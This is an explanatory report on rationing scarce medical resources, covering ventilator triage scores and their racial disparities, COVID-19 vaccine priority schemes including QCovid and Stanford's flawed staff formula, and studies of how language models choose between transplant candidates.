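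Minnesota's triage score combined the SOFA organ-failure score with points for other illnesses and for being expected to need a ventilator for more than three days. In *Operationalizing Ethical Guidance for Ventilator Allocation in Minnesota*, Kesler, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that 96% of patients with 6 points or more died within three months. But these patients accounted for only 27% of all deaths, and patients with 5 points died less often than those with 4. The state had also put scores of 5 and 6 in the same priority group, although among patients without COVID-19, about 50% of those with 5 points died, compared with 96% of those with 6.

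Different protocols may also select different patients. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (Wunsch, Hill and colleagues, 2020) applied two protocols to intensive care patients from before the pandemic. One put 4.3% of patients in its lowest group and the other put 8.9%, and the two groups contained mostly different patients.

Among COVID-19 patients, age predicted death better than SOFA score did. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (2024) reports that only 33% of COVID-19 patients with a SOFA score of 6 or more died, even though many guidelines used that cutoff to identify people unlikely to survive. SOFA was the better predictor in an earlier group of intensive care patients without COVID-19, so planners who tested their protocol on past patients would have chosen the wrong measure for COVID-19.

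*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) compared a lottery with five other protocols on 3,707 hospital admissions in Rochester, New York. It adapted the design of *Simulation of Ventilator Allocation in Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19* (Bhavani, Luo and colleagues, 2021). The simulation drew 20 patients at a time and sorted them into ten pairs, and each protocol chose one patient in each pair to get a ventilator. The table shows how many more people survived per 1,000 patients under each protocol than under the lottery.

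| Protocol | All patients | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado 2020 (SOFA, other illness and age) | 26.3 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| SOFA alone, without bands | 16.6 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York 2015 | 13.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland 2021 (SOFA and other illness) | 8.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

New York's protocol did poorly because its groups are so broad. In Rochester, 86% of patients had scores of 7 or less (red) when doctors intubated them, 10% had scores of 8 to 11 (yellow), and 4% had higher scores. Two patients paired at random are in the same group about 75% of the time, and a lottery decides between them. In the remaining pairs, the protocol chooses the patient from the group with the better survival rate. Survival rates were 76%, 56% and 48%, from the lowest-scoring group to the highest.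 Choosing a red patient over a yellow one therefore adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival compared with a coin toss. Averaged over all pairs, the gain is about 13 lives per 1,000 patients, almost exactly what the simulation found.

Broad groups can still be defensible because they treat patients with similar chances alike, which a 23-level ranking doesn't. But Herington and colleagues show that using the full SOFA score instead of New York's bands would save three or four more people per 1,000.

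They also found no conflict between saving the most lives and saving the most years of life, though ethicists often assume there is one. Putting the youngest patients first did best on both, but they note that its legal status is uncertain.

The protocols differed much less when there were almost enough ventilators. At nine ventilators for every ten patients, putting the youngest first saved only three more lives per 1,000 than New York's rule. The simulation exaggerates this similarity because it compares patients only in pairs. With 18 ventilators for 20 patients, eight of the ten pairs get two ventilators each, and the protocol chooses only within the other two pairs. A real triage officer would compare all 20 patients and refuse the two with the lowest priority. This difference may explain why Riviello and colleagues found a clear advantage for scoring in a mild shortage.

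### Equal scores, unequal survival

A SOFA-based rule is unfair by its own standard if patients with the same score have different chances of survival. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (2021), Miller, Han and colleagues looked for such differences in 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They grouped the patients by the score cutoffs of three protocols. Subtracting one protocol's counts from another's gives death rates for narrower score bands.

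| SOFA score | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 6–7 | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 15.5% |
| 9–11 | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 12–14 | 43.8% | 43.3% |
| 15 or more | 68.6% | 60.6% |

In most bands, Black patients were less likely to die than the score suggested. They were nearly eight years younger on average, but a smaller difference remained after Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis.

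They estimated that in a severe shortage, one protocol developed in Pennsylvania would wrongly deny top priority to 2,601 Black patients, or 15.6%. To get this number, they raised the cutoff for Black patients until the average death rate among those with top priority was the same for both races. This moved every Black patient with a score of 6 or 7 into the top group. But those patients died at a rate of 9.4%, far above the 3.8% for white patients already in it. If fairness means that people with the same risk get the same priority, the protocol had put many of the 2,601 in the right group, and the true number of errors is much smaller.

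Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, also found that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. They calculated that 9.4% of all Black patients would have wrongly missed the highest priority. A larger study of 166,751 patients, summarized in *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* (2026), found that SOFA and two other scores overestimated deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

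Creatinine seems to cause part of the error. Miller and colleagues found that Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than white patients with the same kidney score, and Ashana and colleagues found that removing creatinine from SOFA made its errors less unequal. One possible reason is the difference in average creatinine that led to the old race terms in kidney equations. Another is long-term kidney disease, which 20% of the Black patients and 12% of the white patients had. Someone who has been on dialysis for years can have very high creatinine without being close to death, but SOFA scores it the same as sudden kidney failure. Creatinine isn't the whole explanation, because the clotting score erred in the opposite direction, with Black patients more likely to die than white patients at the same score.

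Minnesota's protocol counted kidney failure twice, once in SOFA and again in its list of other illnesses. Among patients with 5 points, 25% of those with kidney failure died, compared with 58% of the others. Only eight patients in this comparison had kidney failure, so chance could explain the difference. The state's working group nevertheless removed kidney failure from the list and changed how it scored these patients' kidneys, which lowered the total for most of them by two points.

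Colorado changed its SOFA score in 2021 to reduce the effect of creatinine. The University of Pittsburgh's 2021 model policy replaced SOFA and the list of illnesses with estimates of mortality, and gave extra priority to patients facing structural disadvantage. Alabama's older rules prompted a federal civil rights review over alleged discrimination based on intellectual disability and age, according to *No protocol and no liability* (2020), and the state's newer version used only clinical considerations. Several other states revised their protocols after federal guidance on discrimination in 2022.

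In Massachusetts, critics objected to the original list of illnesses because several, such as diabetes and kidney disease, are more common among Black and Hispanic people. Within two weeks the state replaced the list with the doctor's estimate of life expectancy. Molina, Cash and colleagues (2021), in *Applying crisis standards of care to critically ill patients*, tested both versions, along with New York's rule and first come, first served, on 211 patients at a large Boston hospital on its busiest day. With 50 beds, Hispanic patients were more likely than others to get a bed under all three scoring rules, probably because they had the fewest other illnesses. With 100 beds, they had an advantage only under the revised Massachusetts rule.

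### Accurate prediction or equal access

Correcting creatinine can make the score equally accurate for each group, but it doesn't guarantee each group an equal share of ventilators. Suppose two groups of 100 patients need 100 ventilators between them. In the first group, 60 patients have a 70% chance of surviving with a ventilator and 40 have a 30% chance. In the second, 40 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 30% chance. A perfectly accurate rule gives 60 ventilators to the first group and 40 to the second, and 70 people survive. If each group gets 50 ventilators instead, ten go to patients with a 30% chance, and 66 people survive. The difference of four lives arises because the second group is sicker, so better blood tests can't remove it.

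Something similar may have happened in Boston. Riviello and colleagues found that 15.2% of Black patients were in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of everyone else. This gap rests on 12 Black patients in the lowest group and is barely significant (*p* = 0.046). The score predicted deaths about as well for Black patients as for white patients, and Black patients were far more likely to have COVID-19. If the gap is real, it reflects how ill the patients were when they arrived, which is what some critics consider unjust. Schmidt, Roberts and Eneanya, quoted by Mills in *Racial Bias in Ventilator Triage Guidelines*, reported a larger gap. Black patients had an average SOFA score of 9.2, compared with 7.5 for white patients, and triage by SOFA alone gave ventilators to 44% of the Black patients and 54% of the white patients.

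Higher scores don't always mean more deaths, though. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* reports higher peak SOFA scores among Black COVID-19 patients but no significant difference in deaths. When a higher score doesn't reflect a higher risk, a better predictor could improve both accuracy and equal access, but when the risk really is higher, planners have to choose between them.

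Proposed remedies include reserving some ventilators for people from disadvantaged areas and subtracting a point from their scores. Some ethicists prefer a lottery, but in the Boston simulation a lottery caused more deaths overall and didn't consistently help any racial group.

The Rochester results show that equality between groups can also be bad for the groups it is supposed to protect. New York's rule saved about the same number of lives per 1,000 patients in each group. Compared with putting the youngest first, it saved nine more white patients per 1,000, but 86 fewer Black patients and 133 fewer Hispanic patients. Black and Hispanic patients there were about a decade younger than white patients on average, so they benefited most from putting the youngest first. Herington and colleagues call choosing New York's rule "levelling down", which means achieving equality by making some people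 worse off for little benefit to anyone else. The label is a little too strong, because white patients made up three-quarters of admissions and did gain something, but the other two groups lost more in total.

These results come from one hospital system in Rochester, where Black patients had slightly lower SOFA scores than white patients. At the five hospitals studied in *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, Black patients were more likely than white patients to score 6 or more. The same rule can therefore favor Black patients in one city and disadvantage them in another.

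### What hospitals did during the pandemic

Hospitals rarely used these protocols formally. Even where a state had one, it was a last resort. For example, the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) allows triage only if critical care is, or soon will be, overwhelmed despite every effort to expand it, and serious attempts to transfer patients elsewhere have failed.

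New York City had one documented case of ventilator rationing under the state guidelines in spring 2020. The three hospitals in the 205-patient sample avoided rationing by using other breathing equipment and changing how they staffed their units. In Boston, nurses began scoring intensive care patients on April 13 in case of a shortage, but the hospitals added enough beds and ventilators that they never allocated them by score. Los Angeles County came close to activating its crisis standards.

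In 2021, Alaska and Idaho did activate their standards, which explicitly permitted hospitals to ration ventilators. Alaska's standards had the same SOFA cutoffs as New York's, and Idaho's had similar cutoffs and trial periods. We can't tell from activation alone how many patients, if any, lost a ventilator because of a score.

Scarcity affected care well before any protocol came into force. Riviello and colleagues report that the Boston hospitals were already admitting only the most severely ill patients to intensive care, and that doctors intubated patients only after other breathing treatments had failed. Doctors made these decisions case by case, and it is hard to tell caution about an unpleasant treatment from concern about the number of beds. A doctor who decides that a patient can wait another day for intensive care leaves no record comparable to the bypass code that an organ procurement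 organization (OPO) must enter when it skips a patient. Nobody can therefore count how often informal rationing happened or whom it affected.

If the protocols had been formally used, there would probably have been pressure to override them. *Winning the Lottery* (2025) applied allocation protocols to nine invented patients. They included a 92-year-old man with dementia and a SOFA score of 4, a 27-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had a score of 10, and a 45-year-old nurse with a score of 14. New York's cutoffs would put the man first, the pregnant woman second and the nurse last. Many doctors would find this order hard to carry out.

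Most members of Minnesota's working group wanted to include age in the score, but a minority objected that this would be discriminatory, and federal officials had warned against age discrimination. The group left age out. Many members then expected to feel moral distress if they had to give a ventilator to an older patient with a poor prognosis instead of a younger one with a better chance. The group's later data gave some support to this worry. Among patients without COVID-19 who had 4 points, 36% of those under 65 died, compared with 95% of those aged 80 and over. A doctor who overrode the score in favor of the younger patient would usually have been right about who was more likely to survive, but would have been using age, which the planners had deliberately excluded.

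Even doctors who wanted to follow New York's protocol exactly would have had to use judgment. More than half of the patients in the 205-patient sample were blue at some point, and a hospital with that proportion of blue patients wouldn't need all of their ventilators at once. Someone would have to decide whom to disconnect first, and the original rule provides only a lottery for that choice.

### Better predictors

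A 2025 update, SOFA-2, revised the score's cutoffs and added newer drugs and devices. Its AUC for predicting death was 0.79, compared with 0.77 for the original, according to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* (2026). This small gain won't do much for patients with mid-range scores.

Ashana and colleagues found that LAPS2, a score that uses more laboratory results and other measurements than SOFA, predicted deaths more accurately. But like SOFA, it overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients.

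Machine learning could also help predict how long each patient will need the ventilator, which most protocols ignore. If one patient has a 60% chance of survival and needs 20 days, while two others each have a 40% chance and need ten, treating the first saves 0.6 lives on average, and treating the other two in turn saves 0.8. Minnesota made a crude attempt to account for this by adding a point for patients expected to need more than three days, but every COVID-19 patient got the point, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

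Herington and colleagues describe a more flexible system built by Kim and colleagues (2021), who trained a model to set priorities for critical care beds and chose the cutoff by simulating the arrival of COVID-19 patients. Such a system can become stricter as more patients arrive, whereas New York's cutoff of 11 stays the same whether a hospital is short three ventilators or 100. But Kim and colleagues didn't compare it with the official protocols, so it isn't clear how many more lives it would have saved.

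At the start of an epidemic, a learned model could be trained only on patients with other diseases. The same problem made age a better predictor than SOFA in 2020. By the time enough people with the new disease have recovered or died to train a model, the first wave may be over. Rationing by the model's scores would also spoil the data for training later versions, as with the kidney models. The spring 2020 records are so useful because nearly everyone who needed a ventilator got one.

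Walsh and colleagues are using those records to compare eight strategies, including New York's rule, a lottery, and first come, first served. The simulation reassesses patients as the real protocols would and runs each strategy 10,000 times. By May 2026 they had finished the runs but not yet published the survival results.

### When the best rule depends on the shortage

All of these comparisons assume that the aim stays the same, usually to save the most lives. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, examine rules whose aim changes with how well off the population is. In normal times, doctors often treat the sickest first. In a crisis, they are supposed to favor those most likely to survive. The economists model this as a gradual shift in weight between the average patient's chance of survival and the chance of the worst-off patient. In the simplest version,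 the value *v* of an allocation satisfies:

*v* = (1 − *v*) × average chance + *v* × lowest chance

The better things are overall, the more the lowest chance counts. Solving for *v* gives:

*v* = average / (1 + average − lowest)

Suppose 20 frail patients each have a 20% chance of surviving without a ventilator, 80 stronger patients each have a 40% chance, and a ventilator doubles each patient's chance. A hospital can give ventilators first to either the stronger patients or the frail ones.

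| Ventilators | Who is treated first | Average chance | Lowest chance | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stronger patients | 40% | 20% | **0.333** |
| 10 | Frail patients | 38% | 20% | 0.322 |
| 50 | Stronger patients | 56% | 20% | 0.412 |
| 50 | Frail patients | 52% | 40% | **0.464** |

With ten ventilators, some frail patients go without under either policy, so the lowest chance of survival is the same and treating the stronger patients first is better. With 50, the hospital can treat every frail patient, which is worth a small loss in the average chance. The best policy switches at 20 ventilators, just enough for all the frail patients. With 19, one frail patient must go untreated, and that alone makes it better to treat the stronger patients first, which seems an odd reason to change the treatment of the other 99.

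The result follows from the ethical assumption that people should accept more inequality when survival is at stake than in times of plenty. Echenique and colleagues also analyze the opposite assumption, under which the worst-off get more protection as conditions worsen. The mathematics doesn't establish which assumption is right. Unlike the patients in the example, many real patients who need a ventilator have almost no chance of surviving without one.

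The model does reveal a problem with protocols that switch abruptly from normal to crisis rules. Suppose a hospital applies crisis rules whenever the value of its allocation falls below some threshold. Favoring the stronger patients might raise the value above the threshold, which would end the crisis rules. Treating the frailest first again could then push the value back down, so neither rule would suit the situation it produces. A gradual change in the weights avoids this but would be harder to explain to a family than a fixed cutoff. In the New York simulation, the number of ventilators that hospitals had to ration ranged from 29 on the worst day to less than one on two others, so a hospital with a fixed cutoff might have had to change its priorities several times in 15 days.

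## Vaccine priority: broad groups, a failed hospital formula and spare doses

A ventilator protocol ranks patients within one hospital, while a vaccine program ranks a whole population, most of whom are healthy. When COVID-19 vaccines arrived in December 2020, the US and UK governments relied mainly on broad, published groups. England later added an individual risk score. Stanford's hospitals in California wrote a formula for their own staff that left out nearly all of their trainee doctors.

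### Phases and age bands

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Its recommended vaccination order appeared in *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices' Updated Interim Recommendation for Allocation* (Dooling, Marin and colleagues, 2020).

| Phase | Who was eligible |
|---|---|
| 1a | Health care personnel; residents of long-term care facilities |
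| 1b | People aged 75 and over; frontline essential workers |
| 1c | People aged 65 to 74; people aged 16 to 64 with high-risk conditions; other essential workers |

The phases weren't binding, and states often changed them, according to *Public Perspectives on COVID-19 Vaccine Prioritization*. The UK relied more on age. Apart from care home residents and health workers, it started with the oldest people and worked down, mostly in five-year bands. Younger adults with certain illnesses formed the sixth group.

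Age bands are fast to apply. People know roughly when their turn will come, and a clinic can check their age on a driver's license. But age bands are also imprecise. Parker, Persad and Peek (2022) point out in *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* that under ACIP's phases, a 73-year-old with diabetes and advanced heart failure waits behind a healthy 75-year-old.

The job-based groups were also very broad. ACIP's definition of health care personnel covered about 21 million people, including laboratory scientists who never met a patient. More than half of the doses shipped were still unused in January 2021. Parker and colleagues partly blame the size of this group, but a large group leaves doses unused only if officials keep holding them for people who aren't coming forward. Vaccinations rose immediately when the federal government opened eligibility to everyone aged 65 or over.

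### QCovid: a risk score added to the age bands

In *Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality*, Clift, Coupland and colleagues (2020) presented a more precise alternative, developed at the request of England's chief medical officer. QCovid uses age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index, neighborhood deprivation and many illnesses and treatments to estimate an adult's chance of catching COVID-19 and dying of it within 97 days.

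The researchers fitted the score to the records of 6.08 million adults and tested it on another 2.17 million. The 5% with the highest predicted risk accounted for 75.7% of the deaths. Someone in that group was therefore about 59 times as likely to die of COVID-19 as someone outside it.

The predictions partly reflect how people behaved in spring 2020, when the government told about 2.2 million very vulnerable people in England to stay at home. Anyone who avoided infection by staying home would look safer in the data than they were, like the asthma patients in the pneumonia model described earlier.

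The QCovid score was public in October 2020, but the National Health Service (NHS) didn't apply it to patients' records until February 2021, two months after vaccinations began. ITV News' *New shielding criteria* (2021) reported that 1.7 million more people would be told to shield (stay at home and avoid contact), and that 820,000 of them would move up the vaccine list. Many of the others were over 70 and already eligible because of their age. The people who moved up joined the sixth group, and LMC's *QCovid patient assessment tool* told doctors to vaccinate those under 65 before the rest of that group. QCovid corrected the bands without replacing them, much as exception points correct MELD, but doctors didn't have to apply for the correction.

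Some of the corrections were wrong. According to Pulse's *Quarter of a million under 40s prioritised for vaccination by QCovid*, some healthy young women were told to shield because they had once had diabetes during pregnancy. NHS Digital, which ran the score, later let family doctors remove patients by hand in certain cases. More than 400,000 people may also have had inflated scores because the software filled in default values when their records lacked weight or ethnicity.

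NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* (2021) explains that the agency preferred to overestimate risk. This is sensible for health advice, because a needless warning mostly burdens the person who gets it. But in a queue, overestimating one person's risk puts them ahead of someone else. The researchers published the whole model, so a patient could in principle recompute their score, but only after finding out what their records contained and which gaps the software had filled.

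### What precision gains

*Evaluation of Vaccination Strategies to Compare Efficient and Equitable Vaccine Allocation* (Kipnis, Soltesz and colleagues, 2021) compared vaccine priority by broad group with priority by risk score, using the records of 3.2 million adults in Kaiser Permanente's Northern California health system. One score predicted who would test positive, and another predicted which infected people would need hospital care. The researchers combined the two and simulated 10,000 vaccinations a day for eight months, enough for 75% of members. They assumed that the vaccine worked perfectly.

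| Order of vaccination | Hospitalizations avoided | Household infections avoided | Hispanic members vaccinated | Black members vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,645 | 2,301 | – | – |
| Age bands | 4,362 | 1,722 | 68% | 75% |
| Approximation of the US phases | 4,085 | 2,793 | 95% | 74% |
| Both risk scores | 4,954 | 2,538 | 100% | 90% |

The scores prevented 14% more hospitalizations than age bands did. Age bands prevented fewer household infections than a random order, presumably because older people are less likely to bring the virus home.

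At the top of the ranking, age predicted deaths about as well as the scores did. The two highest-risk groups made up 11% of members and accounted for 53% of deaths. By the study's figures, the same number of the oldest members would have accounted for about 55%. The scores did better further down the list. The first 1.25 million people accounted for 95% of deaths when ranked by score and about 89% when ranked by age.

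Even this advantage may be overstated. Kipnis and colleagues built the scores partly on data from the same months they used to test them, and they ordered the risk groups by observed hospitalization rates, which officials facing a new disease wouldn't have.

The infection score also used race and ethnicity as predictors, which helps explain why it reached Hispanic and Black members sooner. A US vaccine program that openly used them would be contentious, especially now that the OPTN has removed race from its kidney formulas.

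### Gaps by race and income

A minimum age of 75 favors groups that tend to live longer. Parker and colleagues report that 10% of white Americans are at least 75, compared with under 5% of people from racial and ethnic minorities. Below age 65, Black, Hispanic and Native American people also had higher COVID-19 death rates than white people of the same age. Most states started this phase at 65 instead, partly to reduce the imbalance.

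The phases ranged from 24 million to 129 million people, and ACIP also gave little guidance on whom to vaccinate first within each phase. Many health departments took bookings first come, first served, often only online. This favored people with free time and a good internet connection. Parker and colleagues would have preferred to enroll everyone automatically and draw names by lottery.

Priority by place might have offset some of this. A National Academies panel had advised states to reserve 10% of their doses for disadvantaged areas, and two-thirds of states considered targeting by place. But ACIP didn't recommend it, and the federal government kept sending states doses in proportion to population. Counties with the greatest need tended to have the lowest vaccination rates. If the least vaccinated quarter of Chicago had matched the vaccination rate of the most vaccinated quarter, it could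 have avoided 75% of its deaths during two later waves. That estimate assumes the gap in vaccination was closed, which a priority rule alone might not have done, because some people had access to a vaccine and didn't want it.

A place-based rule can miss a poor neighborhood if it averages that neighborhood with richer ones nearby. California directed extra doses to disadvantaged ZIP codes, but the ACLU of Southern California calculated that using ZIP codes instead of smaller census tracts would miss more than 2 million people in needy neighborhoods.

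The effect of looser enforcement is less clear. In March 2021, Stanford asked people to attest on a form that they were eligible but didn't require a letter from an employer, according to Stanford Medicine's *COVID-19 Vaccine Allocation and Information* (2021). This makes it easier for farm workers without paperwork to get vaccinated, but also for people willing to lie about their eligibility. Vaccination totals don't show which group benefited more.

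### The Stanford formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine planned to give its first 5,000 vaccine doses to staff. The list of recipients included seven of its more than 1,300 residents and fellows, doctors in training who often treat COVID-19 patients directly.

The formula scored each employee from 0 to 3.48, and those with the highest scores went first, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) describes the inputs.

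| Part of the score | What it counted |
|---|---|
| Employee | Age, with points for the youngest (about 25 and under) and oldest (about 65 and over) |
| Job | Prevalence of COVID-19 by role and department |
| Job | Percentage positive for COVID-19 by role and department |
| Job | The role's share of all COVID-19 tests collected at Stanford |
| Guidance | California's public health guidelines |

People wrote these rules by hand rather than training a model. Residents move between units and had no assigned "location" to enter. Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) reports that, according to the residents, this gave them zero points. Age also counted against them. Most doctors are over 25 by the time they finish medical school, so residents were generally too old for the points for youth and decades too young for the points for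 older age.

Missing data affected people differently in each of these systems. An untested patient looks healthier under SOFA and gains priority for a ventilator, and QCovid's default values could move someone up the vaccine list, but at Stanford missing data moved people down the list.

Filling in the missing work location might not have been enough to give residents priority. Suppose, with invented points, that age and exposure at work are each worth up to 1. A 68-year-old radiologist working from home gets 1.0 for age and 0.3 for the department's usual exposure, for a total of 1.3. A 29-year-old resident in intensive care gets nothing for age and, with the location missing, nothing for exposure. Restoring the location raises the resident's total to 0.9, which is still below the radiologist's. This fits the explanation from Mary Leonard, who chaired the pediatrics department. She wrote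 that most residents and fellows were within the first 10,000 doses, but that leaders hadn't realized age would keep nearly all of them out of the first 5,000.

Favoring older staff made some sense if the only aim was to prevent deaths among staff. In the Kaiser data, members with a low risk of infection but a high risk of severe illness died in the hospital at 32 times the rate of members with the opposite profile. Intensive care doctors may have been far more exposed than those members, but the better argument for vaccinating these doctors early is that a hospital needs them at work.

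California's rule reflected that argument. The California Department of Public Health's *Guidelines to Californias Health Departments Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccine During Phase 1A* (2020) made exposure at work the main criterion for choosing between individual workers, with age considered only afterwards. Stanford instead added points for each factor, so points for age could make up for a lack of exposure. Overriding the formula would therefore have brought Stanford closer to the published state guidance. Kidney and lung allocation differ in the same way, since kidney categories are applied in order and lung scores add points together.

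### Who knew, and what replaced the formula

The chief residents wrote to Stanford's leaders on Thursday, December 17, the day before vaccinations began. They understood that leaders had found the error on Tuesday and decided not to revise the list, according to NHPR's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020). Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, declined to tell The Stanford Daily whether leaders had known of an error in the formula before the lists came out. He said staff had treated draft lists as final and that leaders began correcting the problem on Thursday morning.

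The Tuesday date therefore rests on the residents' account. But by Sehgal's own account, leaders knew something was wrong a day before the first injections, and they later admitted they "should have acted more swiftly".

Stanford didn't publicly explain why nobody stopped the rollout. Karen Hao, a journalist who investigated the formula, told Marketplace in *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that no residents took part in the decisions and that staff had no way to give feedback. A trial run could have exposed the problem earlier. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, suggested asking staff to enter their job, age and level of training, then checking who ranked highest (Ross and Brodwin, 2020, *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*).

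The first overrides were improvised. Mary Hawn, who chaired the surgery department, asked colleagues on the list to each give their place to a resident who saw patients, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). After a protest on Friday, Stanford gave out doses first come, first served until they ran out. One resident waited 90 minutes, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*. These measures helped some residents, but doctors in the middle of a shift couldn't wait in line that long.

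Stanford then asked departments to name their highest-risk staff. The revised plan sorted workplaces into three levels of exposure, with emergency, intensive care and COVID-19 units at the top. It still considered age and illness, but gave them less weight. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had been vaccinated. Division chiefs and education leaders decided that faculty on the original list would have to wait until all frontline trainees had received a dose.

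The new method gave department heads more discretion, which they could use to favor colleagues. But it also used knowledge of who was treating patients that month, which the formula lacked. UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco had based priority on exposure from the start, without a scoring formula. It put everyone who worked in its high-risk units, including janitors, in the same group and chose at least one of its first recipients by lottery.

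### Doses about to expire

Clinics sometimes opened a vial and then ran out of people to vaccinate. California's guidelines allowed them to offer doses to lower-priority groups if demand had fallen or the doses were about to expire, but only after they had made "intensive and appropriate efforts" to reach the people with priority.

Hasan Gokal, a doctor at the public health department in Harris County, Texas, had no written procedure to follow. On December 29, 2020, he was supervising a vaccination clinic near Houston that closed with nine doses left in an open Moderna vial, according to MDedge. An opened vial had to be used within six hours. In Click2Houston's *Grand jury declines to indict former Harris County doctor* (2021), Gokal said that the clinic closed at 7 p.m. and nobody else there wanted a dose. He took the vial with him and found recipients, including his wife.

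The county fired him, and prosecutors charged him with theft, alleging that he had abused his position to help friends and family. A judge found no probable cause and dismissed the charge in January 2021 (Associated Press, *Covid-19 vaccine theft charge dismissed against Texas doctor*, 2021). The Texas Medical Board cleared him in March, finding that the recipients appeared to have consented and been eligible, and that the doses "would have otherwise been wasted", according to ABC13. The board acknowledged that the clinic had no written waste protocol or waiting list that day. Prosecutors still took the case to a grand jury, which declined to indict him in June (KSAT, *No indictment for Texas doctor accused of stealing COVID-19 vaccine*, 2021).

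The board's findings are strong evidence against the accusation of theft, but the doctor still had a conflict of interest when he chose his wife from among millions of eligible people. A standby list in random order would have saved the doses without leaving the choice to him.

Stanford's error called for different safeguards from Gokal's decision because it affected more than a thousand people and no dose was about to expire. Stanford's leaders should have delayed the list, corrected the formula and ranked everyone again, because swapping a few names would have left other residents just as badly placed. This required someone with authority over the whole program, and the staff needed to know what had changed.

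In Houston, even a sound eligibility rule could leave nine doses in a vial at closing time. An exception for those doses took nothing from people higher on the list if they couldn't have arrived in time. Gokal could also be much more certain of waste than an OPO that skips patients because it expects hospitals to refuse a kidney. Such an exception needs a record of the attempts to find people with priority and a neutral way to choose the recipients. If a clinic has doses left over every night, however, it should change its bookings or ask officials to open the next group, so that getting a vaccine doesn't depend on knowing a doctor there.

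## What language models do when asked to choose between patients

Stanford's formula and the kidney match run both follow written steps. With a language model, a user can skip those steps, describe two patients in a sentence each and ask which one should get the kidney. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation announced a project in 2024 on matching donors and recipients with language models.

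### Fourteen pairs of patients

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Dickerson and colleagues gave nine language models 14 pairs of patients from a study of human choices. The descriptions gave only each patient's age, drinks per day before diagnosis and number of dependents. The researchers told the models that the operation was almost always successful and that the patient who did not receive it would probably die within a year. The patients differed in one fact in nine pairs and in two or three facts in the other five. The researchers put each pair to each model 60 times.

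When only age or drinking differed, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They were less predictable about dependents. Most people favored the patient with more of them, but Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the one with fewer. Its preferred patient also changed in 36% of the pairs when the researchers described the second patient first. Shuffling the order of the pairs changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference in 43% of them. Nearly all the changes involved dependents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences didn't change.

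The human answers came from participants in earlier studies, who had no specified medical training according to the university's announcement of the work by Dickerson and colleagues. The results therefore show how the models differed from members of the public, mostly in Western countries, and transplant surgeons might have answered differently. Newer models have since replaced all nine.

### Consistent models that disagree with each other

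Among people, 17.3% of answers went against the most common choice for the pair. For the eight models with a published figure, the share ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. The detailed results in the appendix imply that each model's share is measured against its own most common choice, so a low figure means that the model kept making the same choice for a given pair, not that it agreed with people.

Two of the pairs show the difference. In the first, a 32-year-old with two dependents competed with an 18-year-old who had none, and neither drank. In the second, both patients were 32, but one had one dependent and one drink a day, while the other had two dependents and two drinks a day.

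| Model | Chose the 32-year-old over the 18-year-old | Chose the lighter drinker with one dependent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | 3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20% | 98% |

A hospital that followed GPT-4o would have given the first kidney to the 18-year-old every time, while one that followed Gemini 2.0 Flash would almost always have given it to the 32-year-old. Neither hospital would have learned from its model's answers that the choice was contested.

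A match run also gives the same answer every time, so consistency isn't a fault in itself. The human figure mostly reflects disagreement between different people, while 60 runs of one model are more like one person answering 60 times. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a hospital would put all its questions to a single system. Their defense is fair if the model is meant to represent public opinion, because a user who sees one confident answer can't tell that about one person in six would have chosen differently.

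In another experiment, models chose between patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. These traits make eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, which 289 people had already judged. The models agreed with people about the two best and two worst candidates but often ordered the middle four differently. People tended to give age more weight than drinking, and most models did the reverse. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People were more willing to make exceptions, for example when the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer.

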